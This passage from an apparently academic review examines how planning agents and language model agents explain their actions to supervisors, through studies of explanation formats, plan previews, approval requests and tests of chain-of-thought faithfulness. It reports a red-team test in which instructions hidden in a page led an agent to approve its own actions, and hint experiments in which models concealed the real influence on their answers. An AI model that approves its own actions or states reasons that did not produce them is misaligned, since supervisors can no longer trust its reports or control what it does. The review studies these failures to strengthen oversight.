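Neither kind of explanation did better than no explanation, contrary to what Winikoff expected. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none (p = .010 and p = .012). Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation in any scenario.

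Trust did not differ significantly between people who read either kind of explanation and people who read none. For both systems, median trust was lower with full explanations than with none. The paper's discussion says that full explanations reduced trust, but the tests support this only for confidence in two particular actions.

Those two actions were flipping the pancake with a spatula and flying towards the charging station. In those scenarios, people preferred the full explanation when they saw both formats. An organisation that chose a format based on this preference would have picked the one that left readers less confident in a correct action.

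Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. Length alone is unlikely to be the cause here, because the full explanations in these two scenarios contained four reasons each, while those in the last two drone scenarios contained six or seven and had no significant effect. The content may matter more. When the drone left to recharge, it had just accepted a request to guide a responder, but its explanation did not mention that person. Readers may have wondered who was going to help the responder.

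### Explaining only surprises

The spatula explanation failed because it addressed an expectation people probably did not have. A related approach is to predict when an action will go against someone's expectations and explain it only then.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied this with a kitchen robot. In their main example, a user asks the robot to take used cups from a table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table but first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Thirty-three students and academics read at least three of six such scenarios. For each, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

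Across 120 responses, each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the model used ratings of 1 to 5, it implies that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 71% at the next level and 89% in the middle of the scale. An agent that explained only surprising actions would therefore leave many people without an explanation they wanted.

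Each person gave between three and six of the responses, and some people probably want explanations more often than others whatever the robot does. Wang and colleagues report an ordinary logistic regression, which treats all 120 responses as independent, and do not mention any adjustment for repeated answers, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests. In a rough worst case, each person's answers would be so similar that together they gave no more information than a single answer, and the interval would run from about 1.2 to 9. There would probably still be a link between surprise and wanting an explanation, but its strength would be very uncertain.

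Participants also rated the usefulness of six explanations of each action:

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher example, the key factor is that the door is closed. The robot can't open it while holding cups, so it has to open the door before picking them up. Adding more beliefs or a redundant step lowered the score a little, while leaving out the context lowered it a lot.

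The low score for a high-level goal seems to conflict with the earlier studies, in which instructors and cooks liked parent goals. The most likely reason is that the user already knew the high-level goal, since he had just told the robot to load the cups. The scores fit this reading, because people found the goal hardly more useful than hearing the action again. The high-level goal also differs from the parent goal, which was to open the dishwasher, and the user did not know that. This is an interpretation, because the study did not vary whether people knew the goal or test the parent goal by itself.

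If the interpretation is right, it supports leaving the top goal out of reports to the supervisor who assigned the task, as in the customer records example. Someone who takes over from her halfway through may still need to be told the goal.

### Two algorithms for the kitchen robot

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms for BDI agents. The first determines when to explain. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that the user expects to follow it, such as going through a door after opening it. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot gives an explanation and adds the action to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets therefore explains each new pair of actions only once. Its developers can also fill in common pairs beforehand and keep separate sets for different users.

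This is a very simple model of what someone expects. It ignores the circumstances, so a familiar pair of actions never triggers an explanation. For example, an agent that checks each invoice and then pays it would explain this step only the first time, even if a supplier's bank details later changed. The published algorithm also compares only neighbouring actions within one plan, so it never checks a plan's first action, although a change of plan often surprises people.

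The second algorithm decides what to say. It works in three steps:

1. Collect the conditions that had to hold for the robot to adopt its current plan and the plans above it. (The printed formula covers only the plans above, but the description and the example also require the current plan's own condition.)
2. Go forward through the current plan, starting with the action in question, until an action changes one of these conditions.
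3. Report the conditions and the actions up to that point.

For the dishwasher, the robot finds the condition that the door is closed, and then the later action that opens it. It can report, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." This report combines an enabling condition (B+1) with a next step (Gnext). Lindner and Olz would also call the closed door a demander, since the robot would not need to open it if it were already open.

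However, the algorithm doesn't select the most important conditions. Deep in a large tree, it would return every condition from the current plan upwards. If no later action changed any of them, it would also return the rest of the plan. That could produce the long lists that participants found less useful. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype in Jason with a simulated robot, but they have not yet tested its explanations with users.

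### Correcting the supervisor's picture

The third approach comes from automated planning, in which a program searches for the sequence of actions that achieves a goal with the least time or other resources. The program works from a model of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and uses up. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) point out that the person watching has her own model of the task. If it differs from the program's, the best plan can look wasteful or even impossible to her. They propose that the program explain the plan by correcting her model.

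Let π* be the program's best plan, M_H the person's model and M′ her model after the corrections. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model. A plan that does not work in a model has infinite cost there. A complete explanation takes her from the first situation to the second:

```
Before:  C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)     a better plan seems to exist
After:   C(π*, M′)  = C*(M′)      no better plan seems to exist
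```

Every correction to the person's model must agree with the program's own model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the program's best plan the best one in the person's model too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, also defines an explanation as an update with this effect.

The 2017 paper's example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who does not know about this expects it to pick the block up, drive and put it down, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. Her model lacks three facts:

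- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The smallest complete explanation consists of the first fact alone. Once she knows it, she can't find a better plan than the robot's.

But suppose she later learns the second fact. She still doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso, so she now thinks the robot forgot to lower it. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define another kind of explanation, called monotonic, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about the program's model. In this example, the smallest monotonic explanation consists of the second and third facts. After hearing this explanation, she still doesn't know that the arm has to be tucked in, and may think the robot could just as well have lowered its torso directly. The plan counts as explained because no other plan looks better to her,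 even though she couldn't say why the robot tucked in its arm.

The program finds the smallest explanation by starting from the person's model and trying corrections until its own plan becomes the best one. Ten differences between the models can be combined in 1,024 ways, and the program has to check whether a better plan exists for each combination it tries. In tests on a standard block-stacking problem with ten differences, two or three corrections were often enough, but finding the smallest set took from 12 seconds to nearly two hours. In a logistics problem with five differences, the person needed to hear at least four of them.

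### Judging a robot's route

In a later paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot plans its route through a damaged building, while a commander outside has only the old map. Rubble has blocked some paths, and others have opened up.

First, 22 people played the robot and explained routes by marking changes on the commander's map. When the researchers asked them only to show that the route was correct and the best available, most marked all the differences between the maps. When the researchers also asked them to use as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently give such explanations, but they don't necessarily do so unless they have a reason to be brief.

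Then 27 people played the commander. They had to decide whether each route was the best one or merely workable, and could first ask for an explanation in the form of map corrections. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. The large majority of those who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. This is closer to supervision than a preference survey, because people had to make a decision that could be wrong. But every route was workable, so nobody had to stop a dangerous plan, and no comparison group had to decide without access to explanations.

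About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues say this was partly because the scoring encouraged caution and partly because people can't always work out the best route themselves. The definition of a complete explanation assumes that they can. A supervisor with a perfectly accurate model may still need help to see why a complicated plan is a good one.

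The robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a route that the commander would expect. In the experiment, the robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that fitted the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, and a compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

Some participants who played the robot left out corrections that the commander could infer from a completed route. If the robot has already driven through a corridor, rubble can't have been blocking it. A supervisor approving a plan can't make this inference, so a report before the action may need to contain more than a report afterwards.

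All of this assumes that the agent is right and the supervisor is wrong, which is dangerous because she is there partly to catch the agent's mistakes. If the agent says that a corridor is clear and she knows that it collapsed an hour ago, she should correct the agent. *Order Matters* (2020), a paper on the order in which a robot should present its corrections, acknowledges that an explanation may lead to a report of an error in the robot's own model. For this to happen, the agent has to present each correction as a claim she can check and reject. The smallest explanation may not give her that chance, because the search finds only corrections that make the plan look right, and the agent's mistake may be in a part of the model it didn't need to mention.

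### Guessing wrong

All three approaches depend on knowing what the supervisor expected, which agents usually have to guess. The 2017 planning paper assumes that the program has the person's model, although Chakraborti and colleagues say that in practice the program would have to learn it. Winikoff's agent can consider only foils in its own tree, and the kitchen robot's sets of expected actions start with whatever the developers put in them.

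Suppose the agent that moves customer records blocks new orders at midnight, and the supervisor asks why. The agent assumes she expected it to keep the shop open, and replies that orders placed during copying would be lost. If she was wondering why it didn't wait until Sunday, when the shop has few customers, the reply doesn't help, because orders would be lost on Sunday too. The reason applies equally to the fact (blocking orders at midnight) and the foil (waiting until Sunday to block them).

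The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask the supervisor what she expected. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves. The agent could also reply, "Do you mean why I blocked orders at all, or why tonight?" In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot starts without knowing the person's model and learns about it through a dialogue. In each round, it offers an explanation and learns more about her beliefs from her evaluation of it. The method still requires her model to be a logic program, so it would not work directly with a supervisor who answers in her own words.

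Asking helps only if the supervisor realises that something is missing. If an agent answers the wrong question or makes an irrelevant correction, she can usually tell and ask again. But if it wrongly predicts that an action won't surprise her, she gets no report and may never find out about the action. An agent can therefore reasonably use predicted surprise to decide whether to explain why it took a detour to the dishwasher, but it should report a payment to a new bank account no matter how routine it expects the payment to seem.

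## How planning language model agents state their plans

The explainers described so far take their reasons from a plan stored in a structured form. A language model agent's plan is usually only text, so developers get reports mainly by instructing the model what to write and when. A separate program runs the model's commands and can hold some of them back until a person approves them. The model, its instructions and this program therefore all affect what a supervisor reads.

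### Thought, action, observation

In ReAct, an early design, a language model writes down its reasoning between actions (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model first writes a thought, such as a sentence about what it needs to find out, and then an action, such as a search of Wikipedia. A program performs the search and adds the result to the text as an observation. This cycle repeats until the model writes a "finish" action or reaches a limit on the number of steps. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still presents ReAct as a general way to build agents.

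At step t, the model has a context c_t, which is the record of everything that has happened so far. An ordinary agent chooses from a set A of actions that affect its environment. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is anything the model can express in language. A thought â_t from L changes nothing outside the model's text. It only extends the context:

```
c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)
```

The model reads this longer context before it chooses its next action, so the thought can influence the action but may not.

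Yao and colleagues illustrate thoughts with those of someone cooking. In "now that everything is cut, I should heat up the pot of water", the cook states what has made the next step possible. In "I don't have salt, so let me use soy sauce and pepper instead", the reason for choosing one option is that another is unavailable. The model learned to write such thoughts from at most six examples per task, in which people had typed their thoughts alongside their own actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the thoughts in the examples consistently guide the agent towards completing the task. One reads, "Next, I need to take it", from which a supervisor would learn what the agent is about to do but not why.

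The thoughts were mainly meant to improve performance. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without them. Yao and colleagues also argued that people could inspect the thoughts to understand the agent's decisions, and edit them to correct the agent during a task. Of 50 correct answers they read, three rested on invented reasoning or facts, compared with seven of 50 from a model that reasoned without taking actions.

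The supervisor usually sees each thought just before the action it leads to, so she may never see the whole plan in advance. In plan-then-execute designs, the model writes the plan before carrying it out, so she can approve it first.

### What a supervisor can read

The supervisor of a current agent may see five kinds of statement. A tool call (second row) is a command the model writes for another program to run. The last column classifies developers' instructions and published examples, not a sample of real reports.

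| Statement | What goes in | Who or what writes it | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | The steps in order, sometimes with who will do each | The model, and the user if she edits it | Next step, implied by the order |
| Note before a tool call | What the agent has just done and will do now | The model | Next step, sometimes with the assigned goal |
| Approval request | The action, sometimes with a short justification | A program decides when to ask; the model writes any justification | Often none, otherwise a goal or an enabling condition |
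| Progress note | Which steps are complete and what comes next | The model; a program draws any progress bar | Enabling condition ("step 1 is complete") and next step |
| Final summary | What the agent changed, where and why, and which steps it dropped | The model | Parent goal, and the failed condition behind a dropped step |

Valuings don't appear in the last column because developers seldom ask for them. OpenAI comes closest in a line of its prompting guidance, where it tells the agent not to stop for routine decisions but to flag any assumptions or decisions it makes.

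### Plan previews

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web, write code and handle files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prototype's lead agent, the Orchestrator, agrees a plan with the user. If the task is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. Otherwise it writes a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do the work. In a two-step plan for making a spreadsheet of recent research papers, a browsing agent finds the papers and a coding agent puts their titles, authors and dates into a file. The user can edit, add, delete or reorder steps, and no work starts until she accepts the plan.

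None of the three fields is specifically for giving reasons. The details could include one, but in this example they only describe the work. In goal-plan tree terms, the plan is a single *seq* goal with its steps underneath. It has no *one* or *if* goals, so it has no natural place for a rejected option or the condition for taking a step. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their plans can't branch. A plan written as a Python program could branch, but they point out that users would find it harder to understand.

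A user can still catch some mistakes from the steps alone. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Surface laptop charger, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft officially sells the charger, she can change the plan as long as the step names the shop, even if the agent doesn't explain why it chose Amazon.

However, accepting a plan doesn't settle everything the agent will do. Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more during a step than the description covered. If the Orchestrator decides that the plan has to change, it writes a new one and asks the user for approval again. But an agent can change its approach within a step without going back to the Orchestrator, and then the user gets no new plan to approve.

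*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts the agent's plan in a document shared with scientific researchers. The document shows the tasks, who is responsible for each, and their progress. Either the researcher or the agent can carry out a step, so researchers can also see in advance what they have to do themselves.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar feature called plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. Because the agent explores first, its plan can include conditions it has found, such as no other file using a function it wants to remove.

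The user's response to the plan also determines what she will see later. She can ask for changes, approve the plan and review each edit, or approve it and switch to "auto mode". In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in her place, and most run without prompting her. The plan may then be the last thing she has to approve, so it has to include any reasons she needs.

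Baumann's *plan mode*, a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a planning process with an extra stage. The agent explores the project, presents a short summary, and drafts the full plan only after the user approves the summary. The user can therefore correct a misunderstanding before reading a long document.

Agents do not make a plan for every task. Under the instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model should skip its planning tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks and never make a plan with a single step. This saves time, but an easy task, such as deleting a folder with one command, can still have serious consequences.

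OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends much fuller plans for engineering work. They should list the requirements and where the plan addresses each one, how the agent will check the result, what happens if something fails, and any important open questions. Linking each part of the plan to a requirement gives the supervisor something close to a parent goal. The recommended contents don't include the options the agent rejected.

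### Notes before tool calls

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the company trained GPT-5 to write "tool preambles", messages about its plan and progress. The guide's sample instructions tell the model to restate the user's goal, outline a plan, describe each step as it goes, and summarise the finished work separately.

A supervisor usually learns little when an agent repeats the goal of a task they have just assigned, but the restatement may be the first sign that the agent has misunderstood. For example, a supervisor who asked for a list of inactive customers might learn from it that the agent plans to remove them.

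The later guide for GPT-5.5 suggests only one or two sentences that acknowledge the request and state the first step. These are meant to make the agent seem more responsive while the user waits, and the guide doesn't present them as a way to supervise the agent.

Developers also limit how often the agent writes these notes. The instructions in *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, another change to Codex, tell the model to describe related commands together instead of one at a time. A copy of the Codex instructions on Mintlify includes the example "I've explored the repo; now checking the API route definitions." This note reports a completed step and the next action but not the larger goal, so a reader who wants to know why the agent is checking the definitions has to work it out from the plan or ask.

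### Approval requests

A supervisor sees an approval request only after a program detects that the action needs approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions to the model can affect what it tries to do, but not what the program allows.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar arrangement in Codex. A sandbox limits the files and networks that commands can reach. A separate policy determines when the agent must ask for approval, for instance before editing files outside its workspace. The agent must also ask before taking an action with an external tool if the tool's developer has labeled that action destructive.

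In Magentic-UI, the developer marks each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button sometimes does, because one button may open a menu and another may submit a payment. In such cases, a language model reads the proposed action and the history and decides whether to ask the user. Its instructions allow only a "yes" or "no" answer, so the user learns that the agent needs her approval but not why the action seemed risky.

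Other requests do include a reason. When Magentic-UI requests permission to visit a website outside the user's approved list, it states the address, the page title and its reason for the visit. The instructions for Codex that OpenAI (2025) published let users restrict it to reading files, allow it to edit files in its workspace, or give it full access. When a command needed more access than the current setting allowed, the model had to attach a one-sentence justification. The model could choose to give an enabling condition, such as "The tests need to download a package", or a parent goal, such as "I want to run the tests".

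Requiring a supervisor's approval does little if the agent can approve its own actions. Mozannar and colleagues tested a development version of Magentic-UI with its protections switched off. They hid malicious instructions in the material it read and got it to log into its own interface and approve actions there. With the protections on, it either ignored such instructions or stopped to ask the user.

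Another agent may also read a request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode in which a second agent decides whether an action may go beyond the sandbox. It considers what the user wanted, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects. If it refuses, it gives the first agent a reason, which often helps that agent find a safer way to continue. After repeated refusals, the system stops the run. The supervisor may therefore never see an exchange of reasons that changed what her agent did.

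### Progress notes and final summaries

While Magentic-UI carries out a plan, its Orchestrator repeatedly fills in what Mozannar and colleagues call a progress ledger. The ledger records whether the plan needs to change, whether the current step is complete, and which agent should do what next. The program acts on these entries, so if the ledger marks step 1 as complete, the program moves on to step 2. A progress bar shows the user how many steps are finished.

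This is the closest these designs come to a stored enabling condition, since the program checks the entry for each step before continuing. But the entry is a language model's judgement, so it may be wrong, and the program would then continue even if the browsing agent had found only half the papers.

Other progress notes are only for the reader. The instructions for GPT-5.1 in Codex ask for a short update when the agent has something important to share. If the agent expects to work for a long time without reporting, it should explain the reason and say when it will report back. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.3-Codex describes that model's updates as more informative about what is happening and why. But the guide also advises developers to remove instructions that ask for a plan or status updates during the work, because such instructions can make the model stop early.

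The final summary usually gives the most reasons. Under the GPT-5.3-Codex instructions, the agent should briefly explain a code change, then describe where and why it made the change. The instructions also require the agent to pass on important details from the output of its commands, because the user doesn't see that output. If the agent leaves out a warning, a supervisor who reads only the summary won't know about it.

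The instructions also require the model to mark every planned step as "Done", "Blocked" or "Cancelled", and to give a reason for the last two. This resembles the factor "I tried N but it failed" in the function by Winikoff and colleagues. Without this requirement, a supervisor who approved five steps might assume that the agent had completed all five.

In Magentic-UI, the final answer includes any files the agent produced and links for checking the result. The user can also review the actions under each step or ask a follow-up question.

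### A request to delete old backups

This example is invented. A company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent finds 212 database backups from 2023 and 2024 in an archive account and proposes to delete them. As a goal-plan tree, its plan would look like this:

- Cut storage costs (seq)
  - Empty the archive account (one)
    - Delete the backups, given the belief that no one has restored any of them in 400 days
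    - Move the backups to slower, cheaper storage
  - Close the archive account

The table starts with a request that contains only the action, and each further row adds a sentence to it:

| Part of the request | Wording | Error the supervisor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | "May I delete the 212 database backups from 2023 and 2024?" | The auditors still need the backups from 2024 |
| Parent goal (G+1) | "I want to empty the archive account." | The company has paid for the account until next summer, so emptying it now saves nothing |
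| Enabling condition (B+1) | "No one has restored any of them in 400 days." | A colleague restored one in March with a tool that doesn't write to the log |
| Next step (Gnext) | "I will then close the account." | The provider keeps deleted files for 30 days, but closing the account erases them at once |
| Valuing | "Moving them would save £110 a month instead of £140 and keep them, but I put the saving first." | She would gladly pay £30 a month to keep the backups |

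The stated action helps the supervisor only because it is specific. If the agent had asked, "May I clean up some old backups?", she couldn't have recognised the ones the auditors need.

She could also object to the enabling condition even if it is true. Companies keep backups for emergencies, and 400 days without a restore may only mean that nothing has gone wrong. In that case, the agent's belief is correct, but its test for whether a backup is unnecessary is bad. Changing its belief about these files wouldn't help, because it would apply the same test to the next set.

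Harbers and colleagues recommend reporting a parent goal and an enabling condition by default. That report would stop after the third row, so the supervisor wouldn't learn that the agent was about to close the account, or that it could have kept the backups for £30 a month. Experiments are needed to find out whether real supervisors would notice these errors.

Even the full request contains only what the agent knows. If the law requires the company to keep some of these records for six years and the agent has no belief about this, that requirement won't appear in any of the five parts. The request also doesn't make clear whether she could reverse the deletion. She can infer this from the next step only because she knows the provider's rules, so the agent should add, "You could recover the files for 30 days, but not after I close the account."

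The agent's settings determine whether the supervisor receives a request. Claude Code has a mode that approves file edits automatically and usually lets the agent delete files in its working directory without asking. In a separate auto mode, a classifier by default blocks mass deletion on cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly aims to block destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. But Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewing agent may approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. "Cut our storage costs" doesn't mention backups, so the reviewing agent would have to judge whether the request covers deleting them.

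### Programs that hold the goals and models that word them

Some researchers combine a BDI program with a language model, as in *ChatBDI*. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes *ChatBDI* as combining language models with a BDI framework based on Jason, and *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes it as an interface between people and BDI agents. If the backup agent worked this way, its BDI program could store the belief that no one had restored the files, test that belief before adopting the plan, and pass it to the language model to put into words.

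The language model could write more natural sentences than the explainer by Koeman and colleagues, without a hand-written dictionary, but it could also change the meaning. It might turn "no restore in 400 days" into "no one needs these backups", which is easier to read but goes well beyond what the program tested. Showing the stored belief beside the sentence would let the supervisor compare them.

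*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) tested a simulated child, used to train helpline volunteers, that combines belief-desire-intention (BDI) rules with a language model. The rules govern the child's state and the structure of the conversation, while the model interprets what the trainee writes and words the child's replies. The study found evidence that the model's dialogues were no worse than human-written ones. Adding the model also made the child more believable and improved trainees' attitudes, though the evidence that it made them more engaged was weaker. These results come from training conversations, so they don't show whether the model would accurately report an agent's reasons to a supervisor.

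The study recommends pairing a language model with a structured BDI system rather than replacing the system with the model, partly because the model's biases make the child's state hard to control. It also proposes that the BDI system give the model the child's internal state and the conversation log so that the model can write feedback for the trainee. A report to a supervisor could work the same way, with the BDI system selecting the reasons and the model writing the sentences.

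A BDI program can also use a language model for part of its work. *astra-langchain4j* adds language model calls to ASTRA, another agent programming language. Suppose a plan calls the model to identify important backups and then deletes the others. The program could report why it called the model, and that it deleted a file because the model hadn't listed it, but it would have no stored reason for the model's choice.

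*NatBDI*, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* also describes, keeps the BDI cycle but expresses beliefs and plans in ordinary language, so a supervisor can read a plan's condition without translation. A language model judges whether the plan is usable by checking whether its condition follows from the agent's current beliefs. This judgement is less exact than a conventional program's test. If the condition is "no one has used these backups recently" and the belief is "the last restore was 90 days ago", the model's answer depends on how it interprets "recently". A report should therefore give the supervisor both the condition and the belief, so that she can disagree with the inference.

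In other designs, the language model itself fills in the BDI structure. In *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025), a model reads a dialogue and generates possible combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions for one speaker. The system picks one combination at random and includes it in the prompt whenever the model writes that speaker's next line. The system uses the labels of a BDI agent, but no program tests a belief or selects a plan. A stated desire shows what was in the prompt, which the model may not have followed.

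*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* lists work on using generative AI to write plans for BDI agents. Once such a plan is in the agent's library, an ordinary BDI program can run it and record which conditions it tested. The program could then accurately report that it deleted the backups because no one had restored them in 400 days, even if there was no good reason for the model's 400-day threshold.

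## Whether the stated reason produced the action

An agent can give a true and sensible reason for an action it took because of something else. Such a report may be plausible, meaning it convinces the reader, but it isn't faithful. The surveys about coffee, bus tickets and household robots could only measure something close to plausibility, because participants read finished explanations and could not find out what had produced the choice.

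Suppose the agent that booked the £40 courier gives as its reason that a van was free that afternoon. A van was free, and the supervisor finds the reason plausible, but the agent may book whichever courier comes first in its search results. To check, she could reverse the list and run the task again. If the agent now books the £12 courier and gives an equally good reason, the order of the list produced the choice. If the agent had reported "I booked the first courier on the list", its reason would have seemed less plausible, but she would have known what to fix.

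### What a stored reason guarantees

A BDI version of the backup agent would not have looked for a plan without the goal of emptying the archive account, and it would have rejected the plan to delete the files if it had not believed that no one had restored them in 400 days. An explainer that reads this goal and belief from the program's log therefore reports things that helped determine the choice. Winikoff's function also uses whether each condition held when the program reached that point in the tree, and this may have changed by the time someone asks.

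In this sense, a BDI agent's report is faithful by construction, but only while the explainer reads the same plan that the program runs. If the explainer reads a separate tree, and a developer lowers the program's threshold from 400 days to 90 but forgets to update that tree, the agent will keep reporting 400.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee covers the stored element but not its name. In Winikoff's definition, a goal appears in the explanation as the name of a node. If a programmer renamed `getKitchenCoffee` to `saveMoney` throughout the program, the agent would walk to the same kitchen under the same conditions but report that it wanted to save money. A belief called `backupsNotNeeded` could likewise mean only that 400 days have passed without a restore. As with a wrong entry in an explainer's dictionary, the mistake doesn't show in the trace, so someone has to compare each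 name with the test or plan behind it.

A faithful report can also be false. If the log is missing a colleague's restore, the agent's belief is wrong, but that belief still produced the deletion. This kind of error is relatively easy to deal with, because a supervisor who knows about the restore can correct the belief that caused the deletion.

A shortened report can mislead even when every reason in it influenced the choice, because the reader may assume there were no others. For example, if an agent reports only that "No one has restored these backups in 400 days", deleting them seems the obvious choice, although the agent could also have moved them to cheaper storage.

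Finally, the guarantee no longer holds once a language model rewords the reasons. The model may overstate a belief or add a plausible reason that was never stored, such as an outdated file format. A developer could have another program check that every sentence matches a stored reason, but if that program is also a language model, its judgement may be wrong too.

### Reasons that a language model writes

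When a language model agent plans, nothing guarantees that the reason it states for an action produced that action. A reason the model writes before acting can influence the action, but so can everything else in its context, including the assignment, earlier steps, web pages and tool results. A reason it writes afterwards can't have produced the action. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and their reasons for using tools may not determine what happens, and may be plausible justifications after the fact.

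Many current models also reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against the practice, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

### Planting a hint

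The most common test of whether a chain of thought is faithful works like the reversed list of couriers:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they count it as influenced by the hint.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

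The faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which a model acknowledges a hint, out of those in which the hint influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in 2025 and found low rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on academic subjects for a total of 41,832 runs. The text hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and a language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible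 updates to the model.

The result also depends heavily on who or what does the judging. Young's second method first searched the chain for telltale phrases, and asked a panel of three other models only if it found none:

| Hint | Single judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
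| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to the single judge, the professor's opinion is among the influences that models mention least, but according to the phrase search, it is the one they mention most. A likely reason is that the judge had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint, whereas the search counts any mention. A model might note the professor's view, write what looks like an independent argument, and arrive at the professor's answer. A supervisor reading that chain would know about the professor's view but would probably think the agent had reached the answer independently.

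The supervisor may not see the model's chain of thought. Young (2026) analyzed the same data further in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searching the chain and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the chain in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used such words in 93% of its chains and in none of its 819 answers.

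These figures probably overstate how much an agent's final summary would leave out. The models were instructed to select an answer but were not asked what had influenced it, so there was little reason to mention the hint in a short answer. The search terms also included words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can occur in a long chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint. Even so, a summary that gives only a conclusion and a supporting argument can omit an influence that appears in the agent's reasoning.

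### What the hint test can show

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves so many operations that any account of it in sentences must leave some out. Zaman and Srivastava found that many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half in some models.

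The same distinction applies to a shortened BDI report, which can omit something even if every part of it is faithful. But what the report omits matters for supervision. If an agent pays an invoice because of an instruction on a web page, and gives only the due date as its reason, calling that reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful doesn't make it safer to rely on.

Researchers can also change the chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the chain probably did not determine it. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and, according to Young, found that the chain's influence varied substantially between tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that DeepSeek-R1's answer does not always result from its reasoning. But Parcalabescu and Frank pointed out, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes,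 that these methods measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and only indirectly how the model works inside.

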